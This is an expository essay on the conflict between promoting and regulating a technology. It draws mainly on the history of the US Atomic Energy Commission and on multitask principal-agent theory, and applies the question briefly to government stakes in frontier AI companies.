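# When the State Both Promotes and Regulates a Technology: The Atomic Energy Commission, State-Owned Firms and Frontier AI

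## What does it mean for a state to promote and regulate the same technology?

Governments often try to make an industry grow while also setting its safety rules. The best-known case is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that Congress told in 1954 both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Twenty years later Congress decided to abolish it. By then, according to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the safety work, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. People who study government still disagree about how much harm combining the jobs does, and whether separating them is enough to fix the problem. The same question has recently come up for artificial intelligence, because public money is going to companies whose products governments also have to oversee.

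Promotion here means state action that aims to make an industry grow, such as subsidies, research funding, insurance, share purchases, or advocacy by ministers. Regulation means setting and enforcing binding limits on an industry to protect the public. Advice and voluntary pledges do not count as regulation because a company can ignore them without penalty. Whether an act is promotion or regulation depends on its aim, even if it also has the other effect. Strict inspection of aircraft, for example, limits what airlines may do but also persuades people to fly. The two roles conflict when a decision that would protect the public would also reduce the industry's growth, and the same people, or the same government, must answer for both.

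A state can stand in several relations to one industry at once:

- As funder, it pays for research or gives grants, cheap loans and tax relief.
- As owner, it holds some or all of a company's shares and may appoint directors.
- As customer, it buys the product, sometimes as the largest buyer.
- As insurer, it bears losses that private insurers will not cover, or stands behind a company's debts.
- As regulator, it writes rules, issues licences, inspects and punishes.
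- As treaty negotiator, it agrees limits with other states and answers for its own industry's compliance.

A state that funds or owns an industry plainly gains when the industry expands. A state that insures one has mixed incentives, because it will pay for an accident and so has a reason to prevent one, yet it usually offers the insurance to get the industry started. The main international guidance on state ownership is the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015, revised 2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The *Recommendation* warns that a state which makes policy, regulates a market and owns companies in it becomes both player and referee. It also recommends separating the office that holds the state's shares from any part of government that buys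 from the company or supplies it. These guidelines are concerned with fair competition between state-owned and private companies. The same conflict of roles arises in safety regulation, but the guidelines don't provide evidence about accidents.

### Three arrangements in which the roles collide

The conflict between promoting and regulating a technology takes three common forms. One agency does both jobs, separate agencies do them under a government that wants the industry to grow, or the state owns the company it regulates.

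A body has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote and to regulate the same activity. The AEC had one, and so does the US Bureau of Land Management, which manages a large share of federal land. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) lists among the Bureau's duties getting the most oil and minerals out of that land and protecting its soil, air and water. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole 2015) points out that the Bureau leases plots to private firms for oil and gas exploration and then regulates their production. The Bureau therefore has to weigh both duties each time it considers an application to drill. Congress sometimes ranks the duties in advance. On Biber's reading, it put conservation above visitor facilities in the national parks, but officials still have to judge how much tourist development is too much.

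Reformers usually respond to a dual mandate by separating the two roles. The weaker form, functional separation, keeps both roles in one organisation but puts them in different divisions with internal barriers. Carrigan and Poole describe barriers such as separate chains of command, offices in different places, staff from different professions and computer systems that do not connect. The stronger form, structural separation, places promotion and regulation in different organisations with their own heads, budgets and staff. For nuclear power, Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to take steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This covers companies that run reactors as well as ministries that promote them, but the article does not specify how much separation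 counts as effective.

Even when separate agencies promote and regulate a technology, both can answer to the same government. A president or cabinet that wants an industry to grow often chooses the regulator's leaders and proposes its budget, and can change how it regulates without changing any safety law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regulates employment discrimination rather than a technology, but it shows how quickly this can happen. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who held pro-industry views, as its general counsel. Carrigan and Poole report that the commission's litigation fell almost immediately, despite the agency's contrary culture, and rose just as abruptly when Connolly's tenure ended. The later rise makes it more likely that his appointment caused the fall. The number of lawsuits does not show which cases deserved to be brought.

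A regulator is independent when the law protects its decisions and leadership from direction by ministers or the industry. The usual protections are fixed terms, a board instead of a single head, a rule that politicians may dismiss members only for good cause, and funding from fees instead of an annual budget grant. Many regulators have only some of these. According to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*, independent panels help nominate the leaders of only 46% of regulators on average across sectors. In electronic communications, governments nominate the leaders of 59% of regulators without any such panel. Legal form is only a rough guide to independence. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) treats independence as something a regulator must maintain through its own practice, and accepts that a regulator inside a ministry may be more independent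 than one outside it.

When the state owns the company it regulates, the conflict extends beyond the agencies to the treasury. A state-owned enterprise is a company that a government owns wholly or controls through its shares, even a minority of them. Under the OECD's guidelines, even a golden share, a special right that lets a government veto certain company decisions without holding ordinary equity, can amount to control if the powers are wide enough. Genuine regulation, however strict, normally does not count as control. The guidelines acknowledge that friction arises within government when a regulator takes enforcement action against a company the government controls. A fine reduces the treasury's dividend, and a minister has to deal with the loss from a forced shutdown. In the Philippines, the conflict is within the companies themselves. BusinessWorld, a Manila newspaper, reported that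 the OECD had called for a review of state-run firms there because their own regulatory and commercial functions overlap.

A government can be just as attached to a company in which it holds no shares. A national champion is a company, public or private, that a government favours as its country's leading representative in an industry. The government may support it with orders, cheap credit or diplomatic help, and a regulator who proposes to halt the champion's product knows that the rest of the government favours the company.

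### How the conflict differs from capture and private gain

Discussions of failed regulators often confuse the conflict between promoting and regulating a technology with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, whatever its legal mandate. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding test for claims of capture, under which it is not enough that an industry benefits from a rule. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

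Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, the law that created the first national railroad regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged, and that the railroads could make good use of it. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it is evidence only of what one potentially interested observer expected to happen.

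Under a dual mandate, the legislature itself makes the industry's growth part of the agency's job, so an official who gives weight to that growth is obeying the law.

A dual mandate can create a conflict even when no official is corrupt. It differs from a private financial interest, which exists when an official stands to gain personally, such as from shares in a company she licenses or a job she hopes to get there. Governments commonly deal with private interests through disclosure, sale of the shares, and recusal, which means handing the decision to a colleague. Recusal doesn't resolve a dual mandate, because the colleague has the same two duties.

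Suppose a reactor agency's engineers own no shares in the industry and don't talk to lobbyists. The law tells them to keep reactors safe and to get reactors built. If a safety test gives an ambiguous result, another year of testing would settle it but delay a plant that the agency's own research division has worked on for a decade. An honest engineer can conclude that the safety margin is probably adequate. If the agency decides many such cases the same way, it has in effect lowered its safety standard without anyone acting in bad faith. Biber reaches a similar conclusion from the economic theory of delegation, which studies what happens when one party gives tasks to another. He argues that an agency with conflicting goals will neglect some of them even if no special interest has captured it and its staff want exactly what Congress wants. He supports this theoretical prediction with a history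 of the US Forest Service.

A dual mandate and regulatory capture can occur together, and the mandate probably makes capture easier to achieve and harder to prove. Lobbyists can press the agency to do what the law already requires. State ownership further complicates the test for capture, because the "industry" whose intentions matter is then partly the government. Separating promotion from regulation does not eliminate capture either. Carrigan and Poole report that some scholars fear independence from politicians leaves a regulator more exposed to the firms it deals with every day. Others argue that independence is the best protection when the industry has captured the politicians.

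### Why governments combine the roles anyway

In a young industry, scarce expertise is an obvious reason to combine the two roles. If only a few dozen people understand a technology, a government that wants both a laboratory and an inspectorate has to staff them from the same small group. *Independence*, an entry in the online reference work Regulation Body of Knowledge, sets out a strong presumption in favour of independent regulators for infrastructure, but accepts a regulator inside a ministry as an interim solution where expertise is lacking. Such an arrangement has no natural end date, though, and the ministry may be slow to give up the regulator.

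Speed also favours a single agency. Carrigan and Poole credit combined agencies with sharing information more easily and avoiding turf wars and duplicate work. They add that functional separation, which keeps promoters away from inspectors, also restricts the flow of information between them, so an agency can lose the advantages that justified combining the jobs. Giving a second agency the power to block the first is slower still. Biber thinks such a veto may be the most effective way to protect a neglected goal, but expects it to bring much more litigation.

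National security is another reason to have one body do both jobs. When knowledge of a technology is also knowledge of a weapon, governments want few people to have it, and a separate regulator gives a second group of people access to secrets. The AEC, which Congress created a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, also made the country's nuclear warheads. Secrecy harms safety, though, because it excludes outside critics who might notice a bad decision.

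The best reason to combine the two roles is to weigh benefits and risks together. The US Food and Drug Administration must make sure that new drugs are safe and effective, but it must also review them promptly, because slow approval harms patients who never appear in accident records. A regulator judged only by accidents has an incentive to refuse too much. Carrigan and Poole observe that an agency can treat the benefits and costs of a rule as two goals or as the single goal of efficient regulation, so some of the conflict depends on how people describe the job. The need to weigh both is a good argument for letting a regulator count what the public gains from a technology, but a weaker one for a dual mandate, which tells the agency to value the industry's growth for its own sake. Elected politicians can also do the weighing themselves, with separate agencies reporting on benefits and risks.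 Carrigan and Poole note that this separation makes it easier for politicians to see each agency's work.

How much damage the combination does in practice is contested. Commentators blamed regulators' competing missions after the financial crisis of the late 2000s, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan. Carrigan (2017) disputes that explanation in *Structured to Fail?*.

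### Why the question now arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies and computing that produce them. Developers train a general-purpose model on enormous quantities of text, program code and other data, and the same model can then write, program, answer questions and carry out many other tasks. Training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialised chips, so only a small number of companies do this, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. This makes it harder to write a lasting rule for frontier AI than for something like a reactor of known design.

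All the reasons for combining promotion and regulation apply to frontier AI models. Many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that build them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use them, and governments fear falling behind other countries. The same ability can also help or harm, since a model that finds software flaws for maintainers can find them for attackers. Governments fund the research, buy the products and, in some cases, consider owning the firms. The American Action Forum's *AI*, a 2026 critique, reports that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have separately called for federal stakes in AI companies. The Forum is a think tank that opposes the idea. Sanders wants the shares to pay the public a return and to carry votes that the government could use to block harmful decisions. The public's representatives on the board would then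 reduce its return whenever they held the companies back.

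## How did promotion shape the safety decisions of the US Atomic Energy Commission?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began as a weapons agency. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over the materials that fuel bombs and reactors, and over the plants that make those materials. It also put much of the technical knowledge under special secrecy rules. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran the programme, mostly through contractors. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that in 1952 about 6,700 people worked for the AEC itself and about 135,000 for its contractors. Congress treated peaceful uses as a secondary aim. No private company could own a reactor, so the AEC had no nuclear power industry to regulate.

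Cold War rivalry helped create the government's monopoly on atomic technology and later led Congress to end it. By the early 1950s, American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in nuclear power. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), they worried more about prestige than about power supply, since forecasters saw no immediate need for reactors. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors, gave them access to technical information, and made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. It told the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in that industry and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. The AEC also kept the weapons programme, so one agency now made warheads, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

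The AEC answered to an unusually powerful congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had eighteen members, nine from each house, and both houses referred every bill on atomic energy to it. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee sometimes pressed the AEC about safety, but more often it wanted reactors built sooner.

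Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, believed that private industry would build nuclear power plants fastest. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, pay for some of the companies' own research, and waive its charges for nuclear fuel for seven years. In return the companies would pay to build and run the plants. Democrats on the Joint Committee doubted this would be enough. In 1956 two of them, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC itself build six plants of different designs. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but Walker and Wellock find that the proposal put heavy pressure on the AEC to show that its own approach was working. Some commissioners also saw safety rules as a threat to that approach. In 1955 Willard Libby said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

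The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. After construction, the AEC checked the plant again before granting an operating licence. The company didn't need a finished design to get the construction permit. Engineers still knew too little about basic matters, such as how radiation affects reactor materials, and officials thought that waiting for answers would hold back the industry. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application before the commissioners decided.

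### The breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more fuel than it burns by converting the common form of uranium, which can't sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can. The proposed reactor was much more complicated than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications, and engineers had little experience running breeders.

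In November 1955 the AEC's small experimental breeder partly melted during a test (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). Scientists were running the reactor with reduced coolant and planned to shut it down quickly if it grew too hot. The operator misunderstood an order and started the slower of two shutdown methods. The chief scientist noticed and started the faster one, but part of the core melted anyway, all within two seconds. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat and sped up the reaction. In a well-designed reactor, the reaction slows as the core gets hotter. In this one it could speed up under some conditions, and nobody could yet rule out the same fault in the much larger Michigan design.

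The expert committee reviewed the application on 3 June 1956 and reported three days later. It found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the company could run the reactor at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It had no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe there, but it doubted that researchers would have enough data by the planned start-up unless the AEC expanded its breeder research, and it couldn't say whether even that would be enough. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff he was about 95% confident that the proposed experiments would settle the matter, but that some colleagues were only 50% confident.

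Brooks then wrote in a letter that the experts should take the most conservative view of the danger, and the commissioners should decide what chance of an accident to accept, given the national importance of the programme. This fairly described how the dual mandate worked in practice. In another letter he wrote that new technologies always bring surprises, often in details that look trivial, and that prototypes are meant to catch them. The AEC was designing a larger experimental breeder, but it would not run until 1959, too late to serve as a prototype for Lagoona Beach.

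The dispute became public before the commissioners had made a decision. On 28 June Clarence Cannon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, told Strauss at a budget hearing that the company had no intention of building its reactor any time soon. Strauss replied that the company had already spent eight million dollars and would break ground on 8 August. He planned to attend the ceremony even though his agency had not yet approved the reactor. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who wanted Congress to provide more research money, read the expert committee's conclusions into the record. He also took them to Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, who was already feuding with Strauss.

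Anderson asked for the full safety report. The other commissioners regarded it as an internal document and sent it to him with a request to keep it confidential, and he returned it. The AEC refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan, where the plant would be built, even though Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing staff, had given one to the company in mid-June. In October the commissioners decided that they had to publish the report, and they told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

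Price's staff agreed with the outside experts about which safety problems remained open but were more optimistic about solving them. In July the company had promised to carry out many of the experiments the experts wanted, and on that basis the staff recommended a permit. At the start of August the commissioners approved it by three votes to one, with Murray opposed and the fifth commissioner too ill to take part. The majority added the word "conditional" to stress that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance told his colleagues that the AEC was doing something "that we ordinarily would not do", because it normally wanted to be satisfied about safety before issuing a permit. Waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program", he said, and he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good.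 The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, four days before the groundbreaking.

Vance's explanation is unusually direct evidence that promotion affected a safety decision, because he gave the delay to the programme as a reason for departing from the normal standard. The decision was still less reckless than its critics claimed, since the company could not run the reactor without a second approval. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the expert committee, told its members a week later that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice, and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". The critics also had other reasons to object. Anderson and Holifield wanted the government to build reactors, and 1956 was an election year. Three trade unions challenged the permit, and their federation also favoured publicly owned power.

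The unions' challenge reached the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. The majority accepted that the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until it decided on the operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, momentum would favour the company over the public. The reactor went into operation, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, though nobody was injured. The experts' 1956 debate had centred on other ways the core might melt, so the accident fits Brooks's warning about surprises in small details.

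### The Price-Anderson Act

Companies also worried about the cost of an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but claims from a serious accident might be much larger. In 1957 an executive at General Electric, which made reactors, told the Joint Committee that without government insurance the company would stop work on the Dresden plant, then under construction for a Chicago utility. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said his company would still build its Indian Point plant but not load the fuel.

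Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government agreed to cover up to another $500 million of damage per accident, and reactor owners had to contribute to the fund once they had licences. At first the AEC opposed any fixed ceiling, because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the possible damage. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque.

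The Act protected the public in that it made accident victims more likely to receive compensation. But the AEC, the industry and the Joint Committee supported it mainly because they expected it to remove an obstacle to private investment, so Walker and Wellock call its motive largely promotional.

The Act also contained three safety reforms that the AEC opposed. After the breeder dispute, Anderson had asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead attached the three reforms to the insurance bill. They gave the expert committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC muted its objections because it wanted the insurance.

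### Too few regulators for the boom

The industry grew slowly for several years. Then in 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. It expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to attract other customers, and it did. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants had a capacity of 800 megawatts or more, while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less.

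Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, according to Walker and Wellock. The average employee therefore had nearly five times as large a caseload. The average construction permit review took about a year in 1965 and more than eighteen months by 1970, and each review now raised harder questions. The industry blamed the regulators for the delay, and one utility executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition.

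The AEC spent much more on developing reactors than on regulating them. The figures below come from *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that split the AEC.

| Fiscal year | Regulation ($ million) | Civilian reactor development and regulation combined ($ million) | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 9 | 239 | 3.8% |
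| 1970 | 12 | 229 | 5.2% |
| 1971 | 16 | 232 | 6.9% |
| 1972 | 27 | 287 | 9.4% |
| 1973 | 45 | 335 | 13.4% |
| 1974 | 54 | 386 | 14.0% |
| 1975 (proposed) | 68 | 506 | 13.4% |

The totals leave out the weapons programme and the rest of the AEC's work. The small share for regulation does not prove neglect, because building experimental reactors costs far more than reviewing applications. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished", but it was arguing for a new agency. It also reported that the division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees, which overstates regulation's share of the total workforce because contractors did most of the AEC's other work. The caseload figures are better evidence of a shortage because they compare the regulators with the work they had to do. The table shows that the AEC had begun to spend much more on regulation before Congress acted,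 although the increase came after most of the boom in orders.

### The emergency cooling tests

After a reactor shuts down, the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat, so water must keep flowing through the core. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the emergency core cooling system would pump in more. Without this system, the fuel could melt.

In the early, smaller plants, experts trusted the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. By 1966 the expert committee no longer trusted it to do so in the large new plants, where molten fuel might burn through the concrete foundation. A task force reported in October 1967 that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed. The AEC then had to rely much more heavily on a cooling system that engineers had barely tested.

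The AEC was already planning a test reactor in Idaho to study this kind of accident, but the project fell years behind schedule. Walker attributes the delay to poor management by the contractor, a change of design, strict quality standards and tight budgets. During the Vietnam War, the government's budget office, looking for savings, asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe.

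The commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted a commercial breeder quickly, so Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, shifted safety research money from ordinary water-cooled reactors to breeders. Annual spending on water-cooled reactor research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $7 million in fiscal 1970. The money still paid for safety work, but the commercial breeder was only a plan, while utilities were ordering dozens of water-cooled reactors. Walker doubts that money was the main cause of the test reactor's delay, but he finds that the cuts stopped other tests and put researchers out of work.

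In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They used an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

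The model was smaller than a real plant and had only one coolant loop, while commercial reactors had between two and four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting the emergency cooling system's performance might be wrong, but not that the system would fail in a real accident. Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised further concerns. They suggested that the metal tubes around the fuel could swell more, and turn brittle at lower temperatures, than the industry had estimated.

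Price told a task force to produce a report within a month and wanted no public discussion until then. The AEC did not inform the Joint Committee, although the law required it to. Two committee members heard about the problem while visiting the Idaho site, and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg then hurriedly wrote to the committee. The *Washington Post* published the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

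Walker's account suggests several motives for the secrecy. The Joint Committee was complaining about slow licensing, some utilities were short of generating capacity, and opponents of new plants were already questioning their emergency cooling. Any nuclear regulator would have faced these pressures. But Seaborg was also trying to persuade President Nixon to back the breeder, and a public argument about reactor safety could have weakened support for the project in Congress. A regulator that was not also developing the breeder would not have had that reason to keep quiet.

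On 19 June 1971 the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling, before its task force had finished its work. The metal around the fuel could not exceed 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit if a pipe broke, and designers had to assume that emergency water pumped in while the reactor was still losing pressure would never reach the core. Some plants would have to run at lower power to comply, and engineers estimated the loss at 7 or 8% for two reactors in Florida. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons, since it had no technical need to act before more data were available.

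The criteria did not settle the dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called for a halt to new operating licences. Some scientists in the AEC and its laboratories privately shared some of the group's doubts. In December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for a second reactor at Indian Point said it lacked the information to grant one.

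The AEC then held a general hearing on emergency cooling, partly to avoid having the same argument over each plant. It began in early 1972, ran for 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. AEC experts disagreed with one another in public, and the final rule made small but important changes to the interim criteria. Walker notes that the technical problems eventually proved solvable, which supports the staff's view that the designs were not fundamentally flawed. But the AEC had tried to reassure the public before it had the evidence to do so.

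### Warm water and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

The AEC also took a narrow view of its environmental duties. Steam power stations return warm water to rivers and lakes, where it can harm fish, and nuclear plants discharged more heat than coal plants of the same size. In the late 1960s members of Congress, state officials and others pressed the AEC to regulate these discharges. It replied that the law gave it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to extend its authority, the AEC opposed the bills unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. An environmental agency might also have wanted to treat the two kinds of plant alike, but the AEC was trying to protect the nuclear industry from a competitive disadvantage.

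The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC's rules for applying it, issued that December, committed the agency to very little. It would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments instead of making its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if a hearing participant raised them, and not before March 1971. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials mainly feared longer licensing delays, but they also believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and their staff was already overwhelmed with applications.

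Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules in court. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC, saying that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

The AEC chose not to appeal. Seaborg had resigned that month, and his successor, James Schlesinger, wanted to restore the AEC's reputation. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles, and described the agency's main role as a referee's. A new chairman could evidently change how the agency interpreted its legal duties without Congress changing them. Many environmentalists welcomed the speech, but their main disputes with the AEC continued, including the one over emergency cooling.

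### How lax was the AEC?

The AEC's defenders can point to rules that the industry disliked. Its engineers assumed the worst probable conditions when judging how a plant would behave in an accident, and they required several layers of backup equipment. The AEC informally refused to allow reactors in the middle of cities. The industry objected that the 1971 cooling criteria might force plants to run at reduced power, although reactor manufacturers did not consider the criteria themselves unreasonable.

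The commission's radiation rules were also cautious. It had already tightened them once after the public dispute over fallout from weapons tests. It calculated how much a plant could release by assuming that someone stood at the boundary fence all day, every day of the year. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1% of that permitted in gases.

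In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that the radiation limits could allow 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most radiation specialists thought they had greatly overestimated the danger. Despite protests from the industry and radiation specialists, the AEC proposed new design objectives in June 1971 that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public and answer the AEC's critics. Many plants were already close to the new levels, so the change may have cost them less than the protests suggested.

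A promoter also has reason to want safety, since a serious accident could have destroyed the industry the AEC was trying to build. Mazuzan and Walker find that the company's engineers, the outside experts and the AEC's staff all treated safety research as inseparable from reactor development. Walker and Wellock reject the idea that the AEC was inattentive to safety. All three historians worked for the NRC, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work. Both of the longer histories state that the NRC placed no restrictions on their conclusions, and their accounts of the breeder permit and the cooling tests are unflattering to the AEC.

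The commissioners in these cases faced uncertain evidence and tended to decide in favour of building, but none approved a plant that they believed was dangerous. Walker and Wellock attribute this tendency to the AEC's view that development was more urgent than safety, though not more important. Its officials found it easier to assume that scientists would answer the open safety questions than to assume that companies would build reactors.

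## Why would one body with two jobs neglect the safety job?

The reactors an agency has licensed are easier to count than the accidents it has prevented. A year without an accident may be due to good inspection or luck, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Officials who value growth and safety equally may still spend more time on growth, because the people who set their budgets and decide their promotions can see the results of that work. Other pressures also favor growth. A large development budget shapes an agency's staff, bad news about safety threatens its projects, and halting a project makes past spending look wasted.

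### Measurable work crowds out the rest

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure and reward part of the work. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills.

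In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks. The employer benefits from both but cannot observe the worker's attention, only a possibly inaccurate measure of the results. The employer pays a basic wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured performance. The strain on the worker depends only on the total attention given to both tasks, so an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. The model also drops the usual assumption that people dislike all work. Up to some point, the worker is content to work without a reward and will divide that time as the employer asks.

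Suppose an official's two tasks are issuing licences, which his employer can count, and looking for hidden hazards, which the employer cannot measure at all. If licences earn him no reward, he works the hours he is content to work and splits them as instructed. If they earn him any reward, he spends all his time on licences, because looking for hazards takes the same effort and earns him nothing. A bigger reward makes him work harder, but only on licences. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home builder whose punctuality a customer can measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail she cannot. The result holds even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

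Most pairs of jobs compete less completely than this. When the worker does some of both tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best reward for it is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more attention to each task. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the inaccuracy of the measure. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for the measured task falls by an amount that reflects the harm to the unmeasured one. If that harm is large enough, the best reward is zero or negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more.

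In the model, the division of effort depends on whether the official finds one job easier after doing the other, or has his own reasons to do both. The fact that growth is worth little without safety does not correct this division, so the model does not support a common defence of the AEC, that a promoter wants safety because an accident could destroy the industry. Research on a new type of reactor probably did help with both jobs. Reviewing a queue of applications with too few staff is different, because every hour of extra checking delays the next licence.

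Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. In their model, the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload. This holds even if the two workers have identical abilities. For government, this suggests putting reactor development in one agency that is judged strictly on results, and safety in another that is not judged on output.

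The same model supports a second remedy, which is to keep one agency and stop rewarding it for growth. In the model, an agency with two jobs doesn't always neglect safety. It does so when its overseers strongly reward the measurable job, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did by pressing the AEC for more reactors.

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can group tasks, and that quality and output "cannot always be separated". Licensing is an example, since each decision to grant a licence is both a unit of output and a judgement about safety. Congress can move reactor development to another agency, but the people who issue licences will still have to choose between speed and care.

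### Budgets, staff and careers

Politicians influence agencies through cruder incentives than paying officials a commission on each licence. Biber, who applies the multitask model to federal agencies, lists several. Congress can raise or cut a budget, widen an agency's powers or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. The president can dismiss appointees and block their plans. Using these tools takes time, so politicians tend to use them on matters they can easily see.

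Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress directed it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife. Timber was easy to count, and timber sales have historically provided a significant share of the Service's budget. In the late 1970s and 1980s Congress favoured timber sales over every other Service programme. Members of the appropriations subcommittees, which allocate federal money, also pressed the Service to cut more trees.

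The staff themselves favored timber. Biber finds that the Service's professional outlook, its training of recruits and employees' beliefs about what their colleagues valued all discouraged it from collecting information about goals such as wildlife. Without that information, outsiders struggled to show that the Service was neglecting those goals. The Service gave them much more weight in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people from a wider range of professions. Biber does not blame the delay on bad faith or incompetence.

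The AEC's budget, which gave far more money to reactor development than to regulation, probably had a similar effect. An ambitious engineer could see that the big projects and most of the senior technical jobs were on the development side. Such an agency will tend to attract and promote people who already favour development, so it can come to favour development without being ordered to.

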